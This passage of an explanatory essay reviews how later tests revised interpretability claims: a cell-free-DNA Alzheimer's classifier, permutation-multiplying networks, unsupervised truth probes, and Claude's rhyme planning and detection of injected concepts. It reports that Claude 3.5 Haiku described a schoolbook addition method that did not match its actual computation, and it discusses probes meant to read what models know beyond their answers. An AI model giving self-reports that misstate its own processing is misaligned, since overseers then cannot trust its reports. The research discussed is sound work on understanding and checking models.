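The interval for fragment length excludes 0.5, which is some evidence of a signal, but it ranges from barely useful to excellent performance. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the score by 0.08. The claim that length generalises better than methylation has even weaker support, because the two intervals overlap for most of their range. The methylation interval is also wide, so this test can't rule out a useful methylation signal.

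The companies then tried the final classifier on people with and without Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62). This counts against some other explanations, such as that the classifier detects any degenerative brain disease or the poor health that often comes with one. It does not rule out that the classifier detects a difference in how staff handled the samples, since the Parkinson's samples may have been handled differently from the Alzheimer's samples.

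### What happens to the blood before anyone sequences it

Blood handling can change fragment lengths. If a tube stands too long before a laboratory separates out the plasma, white blood cells break down and release their own DNA, in much longer pieces than normal cell-free DNA. Suppose a memory clinic took patients' blood in the afternoon and the laboratory processed it the next morning, while a research centre took healthy volunteers' blood and processed it within the hour. Fragment length would then predict the diagnosis even if the disease had no effect on fragment length. Goodfire's account does not include processing times or storage conditions, so we can't tell how likely this is.

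The team did take one precaution, which was to replace the raw measurements with ranks within each person. If the average lengths in three regions are 160, 165 and 170 base pairs, their ranks are 1, 2 and 3, and these stay the same if every fragment is five base pairs shorter. Ranking therefore removes a change that affects the whole sample evenly. It would also remove much of the effect of stray DNA from white blood cells if that DNA were spread evenly across the regions, but not a change that affected some regions more than others.

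The second cohort's samples had a different collection history, which also makes a handling artifact somewhat less likely. A handling difference could produce the result only if it ran in the same direction in both cohorts. That is plausible, because both come from Oxford and patients generally give blood in different circumstances from volunteers. Medication, inflammation or another illness might also change fragment lengths. These causes would be harder to detect, because they could accompany Alzheimer's in every hospital. If one of them explained the result, the finding would belong under reading 4.

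Goodfire lists this problem among the study's limitations and says that fragment length might reflect the disease or merely correlate with confounders. Goodfire sells interpretability services and Prima Mente was a customer, so both companies benefit if people believe the result. Goodfire's page for prospective clients, *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, is bolder than the study, announcing the discovery in its title and adding "if validated" further down. The trade magazine GEN made a stronger claim, reporting that Pleiades had "demonstrated" that fragment patterns can serve as biomarkers, without mentioning the 25 people.

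No larger validation seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Goodfire says that tests in larger cohorts and laboratory work are under way, and promises a publication. GEN reports that Prima Mente is running Pleiades in a clinical study at 15 British sites, which could supply the patients. A good score for Pleiades as a whole would not validate the length features, because Pleiades also has access to methylation. The companies would need to report the result for the 11 length features separately, without refitting them.

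Testing about 400 new people would narrow the confidence interval to roughly a quarter of its present width. A score near 0.78 would then be good evidence of a real signal, provided the samples came from several centres and staff who did not know the diagnoses handled them all the same way. The case for a discovery about Alzheimer's would be stronger if the score also rose with established markers of the disease, such as the protein p-tau217, and held up among people who took similar medication and had similar other illnesses. A score close to 0.5 would suggest the first result was a fluke or a peculiarity of the Oxford samples.

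A much cheaper experiment could test the handling explanation directly. A laboratory could take two tubes of blood from each of a few dozen healthy people, process one immediately and the other a day later, and run the classifier on both. If the delay changed the scores by about as much as Alzheimer's appears to, the original result would be worth little until the companies published the processing times. If the scores hardly changed, delay would be an unlikely explanation, and the remaining doubts would be about storage, medication and the small number of patients.

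## How networks multiply permutations and store beliefs: two claims revised by later tests

Researchers can test a claim about how a network works on the network itself, as often as they like, but such claims can still be wrong. One claim was that small networks combine permutations by multiplying matrices. Another was that a method can find what a language model knows to be true without learning from any correct answers. Most of the measurements behind both claims have held up, but later researchers found other explanations that fit them.

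### A network that seemed to multiply matrices

Doing one permutation, or reordering, after another gives a third, and the result depends on which comes first. Swapping the first two of three cards and then the last two turns A B C into B C A, while the opposite order gives C A B. The permutations of a set of objects form a group, which means that combining two of them or undoing one always gives a permutation of the same objects. Mathematicians call combining permutations "multiplication". The group of permutations of five objects, S₅, has 120 members, so its multiplication table has 14,400 entries.

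Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to fill in this table. Each network receives two of the 120 labels, with no sign that they stand for permutations, and scores each of the 120 possible answers. It memorises its training examples early and only much later gets the rest of the table right.

To explain how, the researchers used representation theory, a branch of mathematics that represents the members of a group as matrices. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each permutation so that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy), where xy means doing y and then x. The "sign" representation assigns +1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. The "standard" representation of S₅ uses 4 × 4 matrices. The trace of each matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) is one less than the number of objects the permutation leaves in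 place. The trace is 4 for the permutation that changes nothing and at most 2 for any other, because every other permutation moves at least two of the five objects.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network works in three steps:

1. It looks up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. Its hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(xy).
3. It scores each candidate z by the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ undoes z.

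If z is the right answer, z⁻¹ undoes xy completely and the standard trace is 4. A candidate one swap away gets 2. Adding the sign changes these scores to 5 and 1, which widens the gap from 2 to 4. The researchers knew of no earlier description of this algorithm, although it generalises one that Nanda and colleagues had found in networks that do clock arithmetic.

Most of the evidence came from one network with 128 hidden neurons. The traces for the sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in its scores. Nearly all the variation in its input tables lay in 17 of 120 possible directions, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix. The researchers could recover ρ(xy) almost exactly from the hidden activations. Ablating the directions that carried the standard ρ(xy) raised the network's loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing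 (4.79).

None of the tests directly showed the network doing the multiplication in step 2, and the recovered matrices are weaker evidence for it than they seem. If the scores follow the traces, a linear formula can recover ρ(xy) from the scores. Because the network's last layer is linear, the activations behind the scores must then contain ρ(xy) too, however the network worked out the answer. For the same reason, ablating ρ(xy) would ruin any network with this pattern of scores.

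Chughtai and colleagues also trained networks on six other groups and repeated the S₅ training from 50 random starting points. They found signs of their algorithm in all of these networks, but the representations the networks used varied from run to run. They concluded that networks learn the same general method but can implement it with different circuits.

### The same network, explained with cosets

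Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. Their account uses subgroups, such as the permutations that leave object 4 in place. These form a subgroup because combining any two of them also leaves object 4 in place. If you follow each of them with a swap of places 1 and 4, you get all the permutations that send object 4 to place 1, and this set is called a coset of the subgroup.

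In their account, each neuron checks whether the answer belongs to one coset. It does so by adding a number for each input. Take a neuron concerned with whether the object that starts in place 5 ends up in place 1:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added if y moves the object from place 5 to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Added if x moves the object in this place to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

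The two numbers cancel only if the places match, in which case the object ends up in place 1. The ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so a second neuron with all the signs reversed has to cover those cases. One of the two neurons is therefore active whenever the object is *not* in place 1. With neurons like these for all 25 combinations of object and place, the network can rule out every wrong answer.

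This also produces the pattern of scores that Chughtai and colleagues found. A candidate scores high if it shares many cosets with the right answer, which in this example means putting many objects in the same places. The number of matching places, minus one, is the standard trace, so we can't tell from the scores whether a network multiplies matrices or counts matching places.

The weights can distinguish the two explanations. If a neuron merely used a mixture of the 16 matrix entries, its input weights would normally take many different values. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on the permutations of six objects, and found that most neurons had only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. Neurons that used the same coset also had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4%. The correlation was about zero for neurons that used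 different but closely related subgroups, which often share a representation. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign, where it just means multiplying +1s and −1s.

They then altered the trained S₅ networks to see whether they would break in the ways the coset account predicts.

| Change | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Exchange the two input tables | 1% |
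| Reverse the sign of one input's numbers | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100%, with a lower loss |

The last result impressed Stander and colleagues most. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value improved the networks, even though training had fitted the weights to the ReLU. This makes sense under the coset account, because an absolute value detects any nonzero total without a second neuron, but the researchers saw no reason for it in the matrix account.

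### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) set a harder test in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They argued that someone who understands a small network should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less work than trying every input, which requires no understanding.

The method builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far it scores the right answer above the best wrong one. It then calculates the most that this lead could shrink in the real network. If the lead is 5 and could shrink by at most 3, the real network must be right on that input. If it could shrink by 6, the real network might be right or wrong. The share of inputs that pass this test is a proved minimum for the real network's accuracy. A false explanation can't inflate this minimum, because the method measures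 how far the real network is from the idealised one instead of assuming the explanation is true.

They trained 100 networks on S₅, all with essentially perfect accuracy. Proofs based on the coset account guaranteed a minimum accuracy of only 0% for every network, because the account leaves too much open. For instance, it requires a neuron's total to be zero when the answer is in the coset, but doesn't require the total to be far from zero otherwise. The matrix account gave no useful guarantee either, because it treats the multiplication in the hidden layer as a black box.

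Wu and colleagues looked for what was missing and found a structure that both earlier teams had overlooked. The standard representation acts on four-dimensional space, where five evenly spaced vectors point to the corners of a shape like a tetrahedron with one corner too many. Each matrix ρ(x) just shuffles these five corners. A complete circuit has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of corners, and all of them measure the corners' heights, h₁ to h₅, along the same direction. For vectors of length 1, the sum over the neurons works out, up to an overall scale, as

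score(z) = S/4 − (5/4) Σ_j ReLU(h_π(j) − h_j).

S is the same for every candidate, and π = x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the shuffle that remains after undoing x and y. For the right answer, π moves no corners, so the penalty is zero. Any wrong answer moves at least one corner up, which makes the penalty positive as long as the heights all differ. With heights of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, S is 40, the right answer scores 10, and a candidate that swaps the top two corners scores 7.5.

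Those heights are the numbers in the coset example. Each input weight is the height of one of five corners, so it can take only five values, and the coset determines which. The weights also come from the entries of ρ(x), as Chughtai and colleagues had noticed, but the network has no separate step that multiplies ρ(x) by ρ(y).

The formula also explains the results of Stander and colleagues' alterations. Since π only rearranges the corners, the upward and downward moves have equal totals. Reversing both signs counts the downward moves instead of the upward ones, which leaves every lead unchanged. Taking the absolute value counts both and doubles every lead. When a loss is this small, doubling the leads roughly squares it, and 0.000002 squared is 4 × 10⁻¹². Stander and colleagues' table lists about 4 × 10⁻¹³, although their text describes a smaller drop. The alterations were therefore good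 evidence against some explanations but could not distinguish the coset account from this one. Wu and colleagues confirmed this weakness by making the same alterations to a network that they knew could not fit the coset account, and the results went in the same direction.

With the new account, the proved minimum was at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, and the calculation took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. But the minimum was 0% for about half of the networks, which Wu and colleagues don't claim to understand. Many of these broke the pattern because their neurons did not share one direction or some pairs of corners had no neuron.

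They also warn that a proved minimum of zero is only weak evidence against an explanation, although a high minimum is strong evidence for one. To get a guarantee, they had to assume the worst wherever an explanation was vague, and they may have been stricter than necessary with the coset account.

### What is left of the two accounts

Both teams were right about the individual neurons. Every network that Wu and colleagues examined had weights that fit a single representation and weights that are constant on cosets, and the paper proves that a weight function with both properties must have the corner structure. Neither team had shown how the neurons combine. This is reading 2 from the first section, since the measurements were sound but the algorithms inferred from them went beyond what they showed.

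The corners also explain a result that Chughtai and colleagues had left unexplained. Their networks learned the standard representation much more often than another representation with matrices of the same size. The other representation needs at least ten vectors instead of five, and therefore 100 neurons instead of 25.

Later theory supports the representation half of the explanation. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron to a single representation from almost any random start, and that the neuron's input and output weights line up as Wu and colleagues had observed. Where the order of multiplication doesn't matter, as in clock arithmetic, each neuron ends up with the representation that was strongest in it at the start, which would explain why different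 runs learn different ones. The proof applies to networks that square their inputs instead of using a ReLU and are trained on the whole table with an approximation of the usual loss. It does not imply that weights take only a few values, so the coset half is still supported only by observation.

A dispute over clock arithmetic has developed similarly. Researchers had described two different algorithms for it, the "clock" and the "pizza". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that both work with approximate cosets and are low-level variants of one method. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that such networks also capture notions like the identity element, commutativity and subgroups.

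### Looking for truth without labels

Language models learn to imitate text, including its mistakes, so their answers may be worse than the information inside them would allow. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) reported that they could read this information directly from the activations, without needing statements that people had labelled true or false. Training a probe on such labels fails for questions that people can't answer.

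Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts by answering each question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Call these texts x⁺ and x⁻. The researchers run the model on both and take its activations. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. Then they train a linear probe p, which gives each text a number between 0 and 1, to minimise

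(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

averaged over all the questions. The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second is small if at least one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. For the question about cats, some possible values are:

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
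|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows have opposite answers but the same perfect loss, so the method can sort questions into two groups but can't identify which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues tried both options and kept whichever was more accurate. That requires a few labels, though they also describe a way to choose without labels.

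"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models on ten sets of questions, on subjects including film reviews, news topics and common sense. Its method, which uses no labels, was right 71.2% of the time on average, leaving out one model that had been trained on most of these datasets. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. A probe trained on one dataset often worked on others, which suggested that the models had a general representation of truth.

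In the most striking test, the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. Accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% for the model, UnifiedQA, but rose from 82.1% to 83.8% for the probe. The model may still have represented correct answers that it no longer gave, but a footnote weakens the evidence for this. Correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the unusual format may have lowered the model's accuracy.

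### Any yes-or-no feature minimises the loss

Burns and colleagues had argued that few other features in a language model would be as consistent as truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy the loss as well as truth does. If h is any such feature, with the value 1 or 0, then setting p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes the first term of the loss (h − h)² = 0. The second term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.

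For example, let h be 1 if the question has an odd number of words and 0 otherwise. The probe then answers yes to "Are cats mammals?", which has three words, and no to "Is Paris in France?", which has four. The loss is zero for both answers.

Real probes seldom reach exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers the values in between. Given any probe and any alternative set of answers, both of the probe's numbers can be replaced with one minus themselves wherever the two disagree, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. This reverses the probe's answer but leaves the first term of the loss at 0.01. The second term falls from 0.04 to 0.01, but only because the original loss is slightly biased towards low numbers. Under a version that Farquhar and colleagues corrected for this bias, the loss is identical.

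The theorems remove the original reason for expecting the method to find truth. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show that a linear probe can express every such feature or that training would find it. Which feature the method does find must depend on something else, and the obvious candidate is how much each feature stands out in the activations.

To test this, the researchers added distracting features to the text. In one experiment with the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, they ended each film review prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, though others that differed only in their random starting values did not.

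In the next experiment, a character called Alice gave an opinion of each review, again chosen at random. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion and not the review's sentiment. A probe trained with labels still did well in all the experiments, so the model still encoded the review's sentiment. A model trained to follow instructions showed the effect as clearly only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically.

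A third version of the prompt never stated Alice's opinion of the text being classified. It showed her sorting other texts by topic and mislabeling every one about a company because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes gave the answer Alice would have given, and on other topics they were accurate. In this version, Alice had little effect on two simpler methods that look for groups in the activations.

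The researchers also tested ordinary changes in wording. On questions designed to catch common misconceptions, asking Chinchilla to interpret everything literally made the probes more accurate. A method that detects what a model knows should not depend on how the prompt is worded.

One of the original results fits the new explanation better than the old one. Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which finds the direction in which the "Yes" and "No" activations differ most and ignores consistency. It scored 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for the full method. They took this to mean that truth stands out inside language models. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also agree on individual questions more often than expected by chance, and infer that the consistency condition contributes little. The 2022 accuracy figures are still correct, but they reflect the datasets as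 well as the models, because the right answer was often the most prominent difference in those ten datasets.

Burns et al. and Chughtai et al. each ran several checks, but in both cases a rival explanation would have passed all of them. A network that compares cosets gets the same scores as one that multiplies matrices, and a probe that finds the most prominent feature is accurate whenever that feature is the answer. The informative evidence came from where the rival explanations predict different results, such as in the exact values of the weights or on reviews where something other than the sentiment stands out.

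Farquhar and colleagues apply the same caution to their own result. They point out that the experiment with Alice's stated opinion fits two explanations. The probes may track her opinion, or they may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her sentence matches the one at the end.

### Truth probes in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers have tried to repair the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes normalising the activations within clusters to remove distracting features before the search begins. In most recent work, researchers instead use labels to test whether a model has a truth direction, a single direction in its activations that separates true statements from false ones on any subject.

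*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports more hopeful, though preliminary, evidence that capable models, unlike weaker ones, have a consistent truth direction and that simple linear probes can find it. It also acknowledges that the probes may not measure truth and that nobody knows whether the models use this direction when they answer.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that, in three models, truthfulness probes trained on one task generally failed on others. Probes transferred better between tasks when their directions were more similar, with a correlation of 0.59. The paper attributes the failures to differences in direction, but that correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation in transfer.

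Part of the disagreement may come from which layers researchers probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models with up to 9 billion parameters. In the 32-layer model they studied most closely, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probe got negated statements almost exactly backwards, rating "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as less true than false statements of the same form.

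A probe that detected whether the city and the country belong together would behave like this. In statements without "not", the two belong together exactly when the statement is true, so negated statements are needed to show which of these a probe detects. In the middle layers the reversal disappeared, and probes trained on plain statements worked well on negated ones, so something closer to truth does seem to emerge there. Earlier work had described truth as a mixture of two directions, only one of which ignores negation. According to Poulis and colleagues, that work happened to examine a layer halfway through this change.

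Poulis and colleagues found that, even in the later layers, probes were reliable mainly on statements the model could judge by recalling facts. When the model had to count cities or do arithmetic to judge a statement, the direction appeared in later layers, and probes carried over less well as the number of steps grew. Telling the model to judge whether each statement was correct also changed the direction, and sometimes helped probes carry over to other factual tasks.

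Labels solve the problem of "Banana" and "Shed" because they specify which feature the researchers want. But they bring back the difficulty that Burns and colleagues set out to avoid. Farquhar and colleagues point out that labels record what people believe to be true, and that there is no agreed way to establish what the model knows. Questions beyond human knowledge would have no labels.

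## Claims that Claude plans its rhymes and detects its own states

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, reported that Claude can choose a rhyme before it starts writing the line, and that it can sometimes tell when researchers have tampered with its activations. Few people would have expected either ability in a program trained to predict the next word. Outside researchers have no access to Claude's internal workings, so they have tested both claims on other models.

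### A stand-in model that people can read

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Language models have two main kinds of layer: attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token separately. To make the MLP layers easier to interpret, the researchers built a "replacement model" in which a second network, called a transcoder, imitates those layers using 30 million features, few of which are active at once. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the activations it receives, a transcoder uses them to predict the MLP layers' output.

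The researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output for a single prompt. They drew the strongest contributions as an attribution graph, with features as points and contributions as arrows, and grouped related features by hand. The replacement model is imperfect, so the graph also contains "error nodes", which represent the difference between it and Claude and can't be interpreted. The attention patterns are taken directly from Claude, so the graph does not explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

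An attribution graph therefore describes the stand-in and is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested such hypotheses by changing features in Claude itself. When Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas leading to "Austin". The researchers suppressed those features and activated features for California, and Claude answered "Sacramento". They say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from that quarter.

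### Rabbit or habit

In the rhyming experiment, Claude's most likely continuation of "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Lindsey and colleagues had expected improvisation, in which the model writes word by word and looks for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

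They tested this by changing the features at the line break:

- When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude tended to end the line with "habit" and worded the rest differently, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".
- When they suppressed both words and activated a feature for "green", the last word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break and not at other tokens.
- When they activated "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, Claude ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time.

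The first test is the most informative because it suppressed features that were already active, which showed that Claude was using them. The change in the middle of the line showed that these features affected more than the last word. Activating a feature shows that the line break *can* control the ending, but the signal might travel along a route that Claude doesn't normally use. One of the successes that the researchers printed for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so either the feature carries the meaning rather than the exact word, or the researchers counted generously.

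Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words, or Claude may not have planned the lines. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, object that the evidence is a few persuasive examples from a single closed model, and that nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce them.

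### Rhymes in open models

A model could represent the rhyme sound it needs and still produce most of the line without planning it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) therefore counts a model as planning only if it meets two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also shapes the words leading up to that word.

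Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no features that pointed to a later word and that, when suppressed early, both removed that word and changed the words before it. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last step, so the model appears to have improvised. The search covered only features that explained at least 60% of each prediction, so it could have missed a faint plan in the poem. The same model sometimes planned on programming tasks. In one, suppressing a feature for the digit 1 several tokens before the digit was due made the model close a bracket early and leave out the sorting rule.

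Maar and colleagues drew a broader conclusion, that implicit planning is universal, from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference to the activation at a single token. This technique, called steering, changed the rhyme in every model when they applied it to the last word of the first line.

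The changed rhyme by itself does not show this. Suppose a first line ends in "pain" and steering makes the model treat the word as "sick". A model without any plan would still rhyme with "sick", because it would match the first line when it reached the end of the second. The researchers' other test is better evidence. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model restored the intended rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme instead. The models were therefore choosing earlier words to fit the rhyme, although perhaps only near the end of the line. A line that finishes "bathed in a golden" leads naturally to "light", even if the model chose "light" only three or four words earlier.

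Steering at the line break, where Claude's plan appeared, had a pronounced effect in only two models, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examined this location in 14 models. Probes could read the coming rhyme from the activations there, and did better in larger models. To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced the activations at one token with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The table shows how often the second line then took the other poem's rhyme.

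| Model | Replacing the last word's activations | Replacing the line break's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B used the information at the line break. The others continued to rely on the rhyming word, including a Llama model more than twice Gemma's size, so scale alone does not produce the mechanism. The figures come from just five pairs of poems, but the gap between 67% and 2% is too large for the small sample to matter much. As null controls, Ma and Rui replaced the last word's activations with zeros or with activations from a sentence about the weather, and neither replacement produced the other rhyme more than rarely. In Gemma-3 27B, they traced most of the effect to five attention heads, components that copy information from one token to another.

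Hanna and Ameisen started with a simpler task, in which they found planning barely one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models whose features they studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, got "an" right more than 80% of the time. The smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, while multiplying them by five made it much more likely. Multiplying random features did not make "an" more likely.

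On couplets, the same models planned forward but hardly backward. When Hanna and Ameisen swapped the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes. But the words the models wrote before the new rhyme made it no more likely than the original words did. Maar and colleagues had found the opposite in Qwen models, possibly because they removed the first line before testing, whereas Hanna and Ameisen left it in and kept steering. The 14-billion-parameter model did seem to plan some short phrases, such as "in the night".

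Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why planning is rare. During training, a model always receives the correct preceding text. If it fails to predict "an", it still receives "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so training penalizes it only slightly for not planning ahead. Ameisen also worked on the original study of Claude, which makes these partly negative results more credible.

There is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose candidate rhymes in advance and wrote towards them in the couplets that Lindsey and colleagues tested, and the failures in other models do not contradict this. It is an example of reading 5 applied to a model, because the expectation of pure improvisation was wrong. How often Claude plans its rhymes is unknown. Planning a word or short phrase ahead seems common in language models, but there is little evidence that they generally plan a whole line from the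 line break.

### Asking Claude about an injected thought

Researchers had good reasons to doubt what language models report about themselves. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the answer and, in parallel, working out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from text, separately from learning to add.

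In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model's reports about its own state depend on that state. To get a vector v for a concept such as bread, he recorded the model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added v to the activations h at one layer, giving h + αv, where α is the strength of the injection. In the prompt, he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about.

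A model steered towards bread will tend to mention bread, so the right word alone is weak evidence that the model detected its own state. Lindsey counted a success only if the answer was coherent, reported a thought *before* naming it, and then named it correctly. To report a thought before naming it, the model has to respond to something being present, which is not part of the concept of bread.

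The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best combination of layer and injection strength, and less often at other settings. Success peaked sharply for injections about two-thirds of the way through the network. Models often failed to report weak injections, and strong ones made them ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. Without an injection, the commercial Claude models never reported an injected thought in 100 trials, so their true false-positive rate is probably below 4%. Models trained only to predict text, and not to act as assistants, raised so many false alarms that they did no better than chance.

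### Whether injection merely produces a "yes"

Injection might push a model towards "yes" whatever the question, and zero false positives without an injection does not rule this out. Lindsey therefore repeated the injections with unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. He also worried that the model might claim to detect a thought only because doing so gave it a way to mention the injected concept. When he told it to name any concept if it detected nothing, it still reported detections in 18% of 50 trials.

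*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that the bias toward "yes" accounted for the whole apparent detection signal in a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. It compared the question about injected thoughts with questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" Injection raised "yes" relative to "no" for both kinds of question. The paper acknowledges that larger models may behave differently.

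Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent answers and Llama in 32%. The researchers found little general bias with simple factual questions, so they tried questions that sounded more like the original. They asked Qwen whether *another* model had received an injection, whether it felt as though it had hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

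At many layers, Qwen reported injections in the other model as often as in itself. At one of the better settings, it claimed to feel that it had hands 29% of the time and said yes about the cow 16% of the time. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than either, so a bias toward saying yes to such questions does not explain all of those reports at these layers. Lindsey's control questions were unrelated to the experiment, so they could not have exposed a bias limited to questions of this kind. Asking Claude the questions about hands and cows would show how much of the 20% could come from such a bias.

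### Detecting a disturbance without knowing its content

Lederman and Mahowald also examined the models' wrong answers. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. Qwen gives "apple" with 97% probability when simply told to name a word. If the model could partly identify an injected thought, its mistakes should resemble that thought, perhaps "river" for "ocean". A default guess suggests that the model detected something unusual but couldn't identify it.

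Two more experiments separated detection from naming. In one, the researchers replaced the model's "Ok." earlier in the conversation with the concept word. This increased correct naming by up to 18 percentage points in Qwen but detection by at most 11. In the other, they stopped the injection before the model began its answer. Correct naming fell sharply but detection did not. Many of the correct names therefore probably came from continued steering during the answer.

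Lindsey's results with other vectors only partly fit this. Claude sometimes reported a thought when he injected a random vector, but only 9 times in 100 and at a much higher strength. Injecting the reverse of a concept vector worked about as well as injecting the concept vector itself, though the words Claude named for the reversed vectors followed no pattern. The detector apparently responds more to some disturbances than to others, and a disturbance doesn't have to represent a meaningful concept to trigger it.

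*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by a group that included Anthropic researchers, traces such a detector inside Gemma3-27B. The paper describes "gate" features that favour answering "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. Very many other features respond to disturbances in various directions and switch the gates off. The model detected injected concepts in 39.5% of trials. When the researchers reset the 200 strongest gates to their normal activity, the detection rate fell to 10.1%. When they switched the same gates off without injecting anything, the model reported a thought up to 25.1% of the time.

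The researchers also tested whether the model's reports depend only on a single "yes" direction in the activations. If they did, and adding the difference between two concepts, such as bread minus justice, made "yes" more likely, then adding the reverse would make it less likely. But for 23% of the pairs of easily detected concepts, both the difference and its reverse triggered a report. A single direction therefore can't fully explain the reports, although one did account for part of the variation between concepts.

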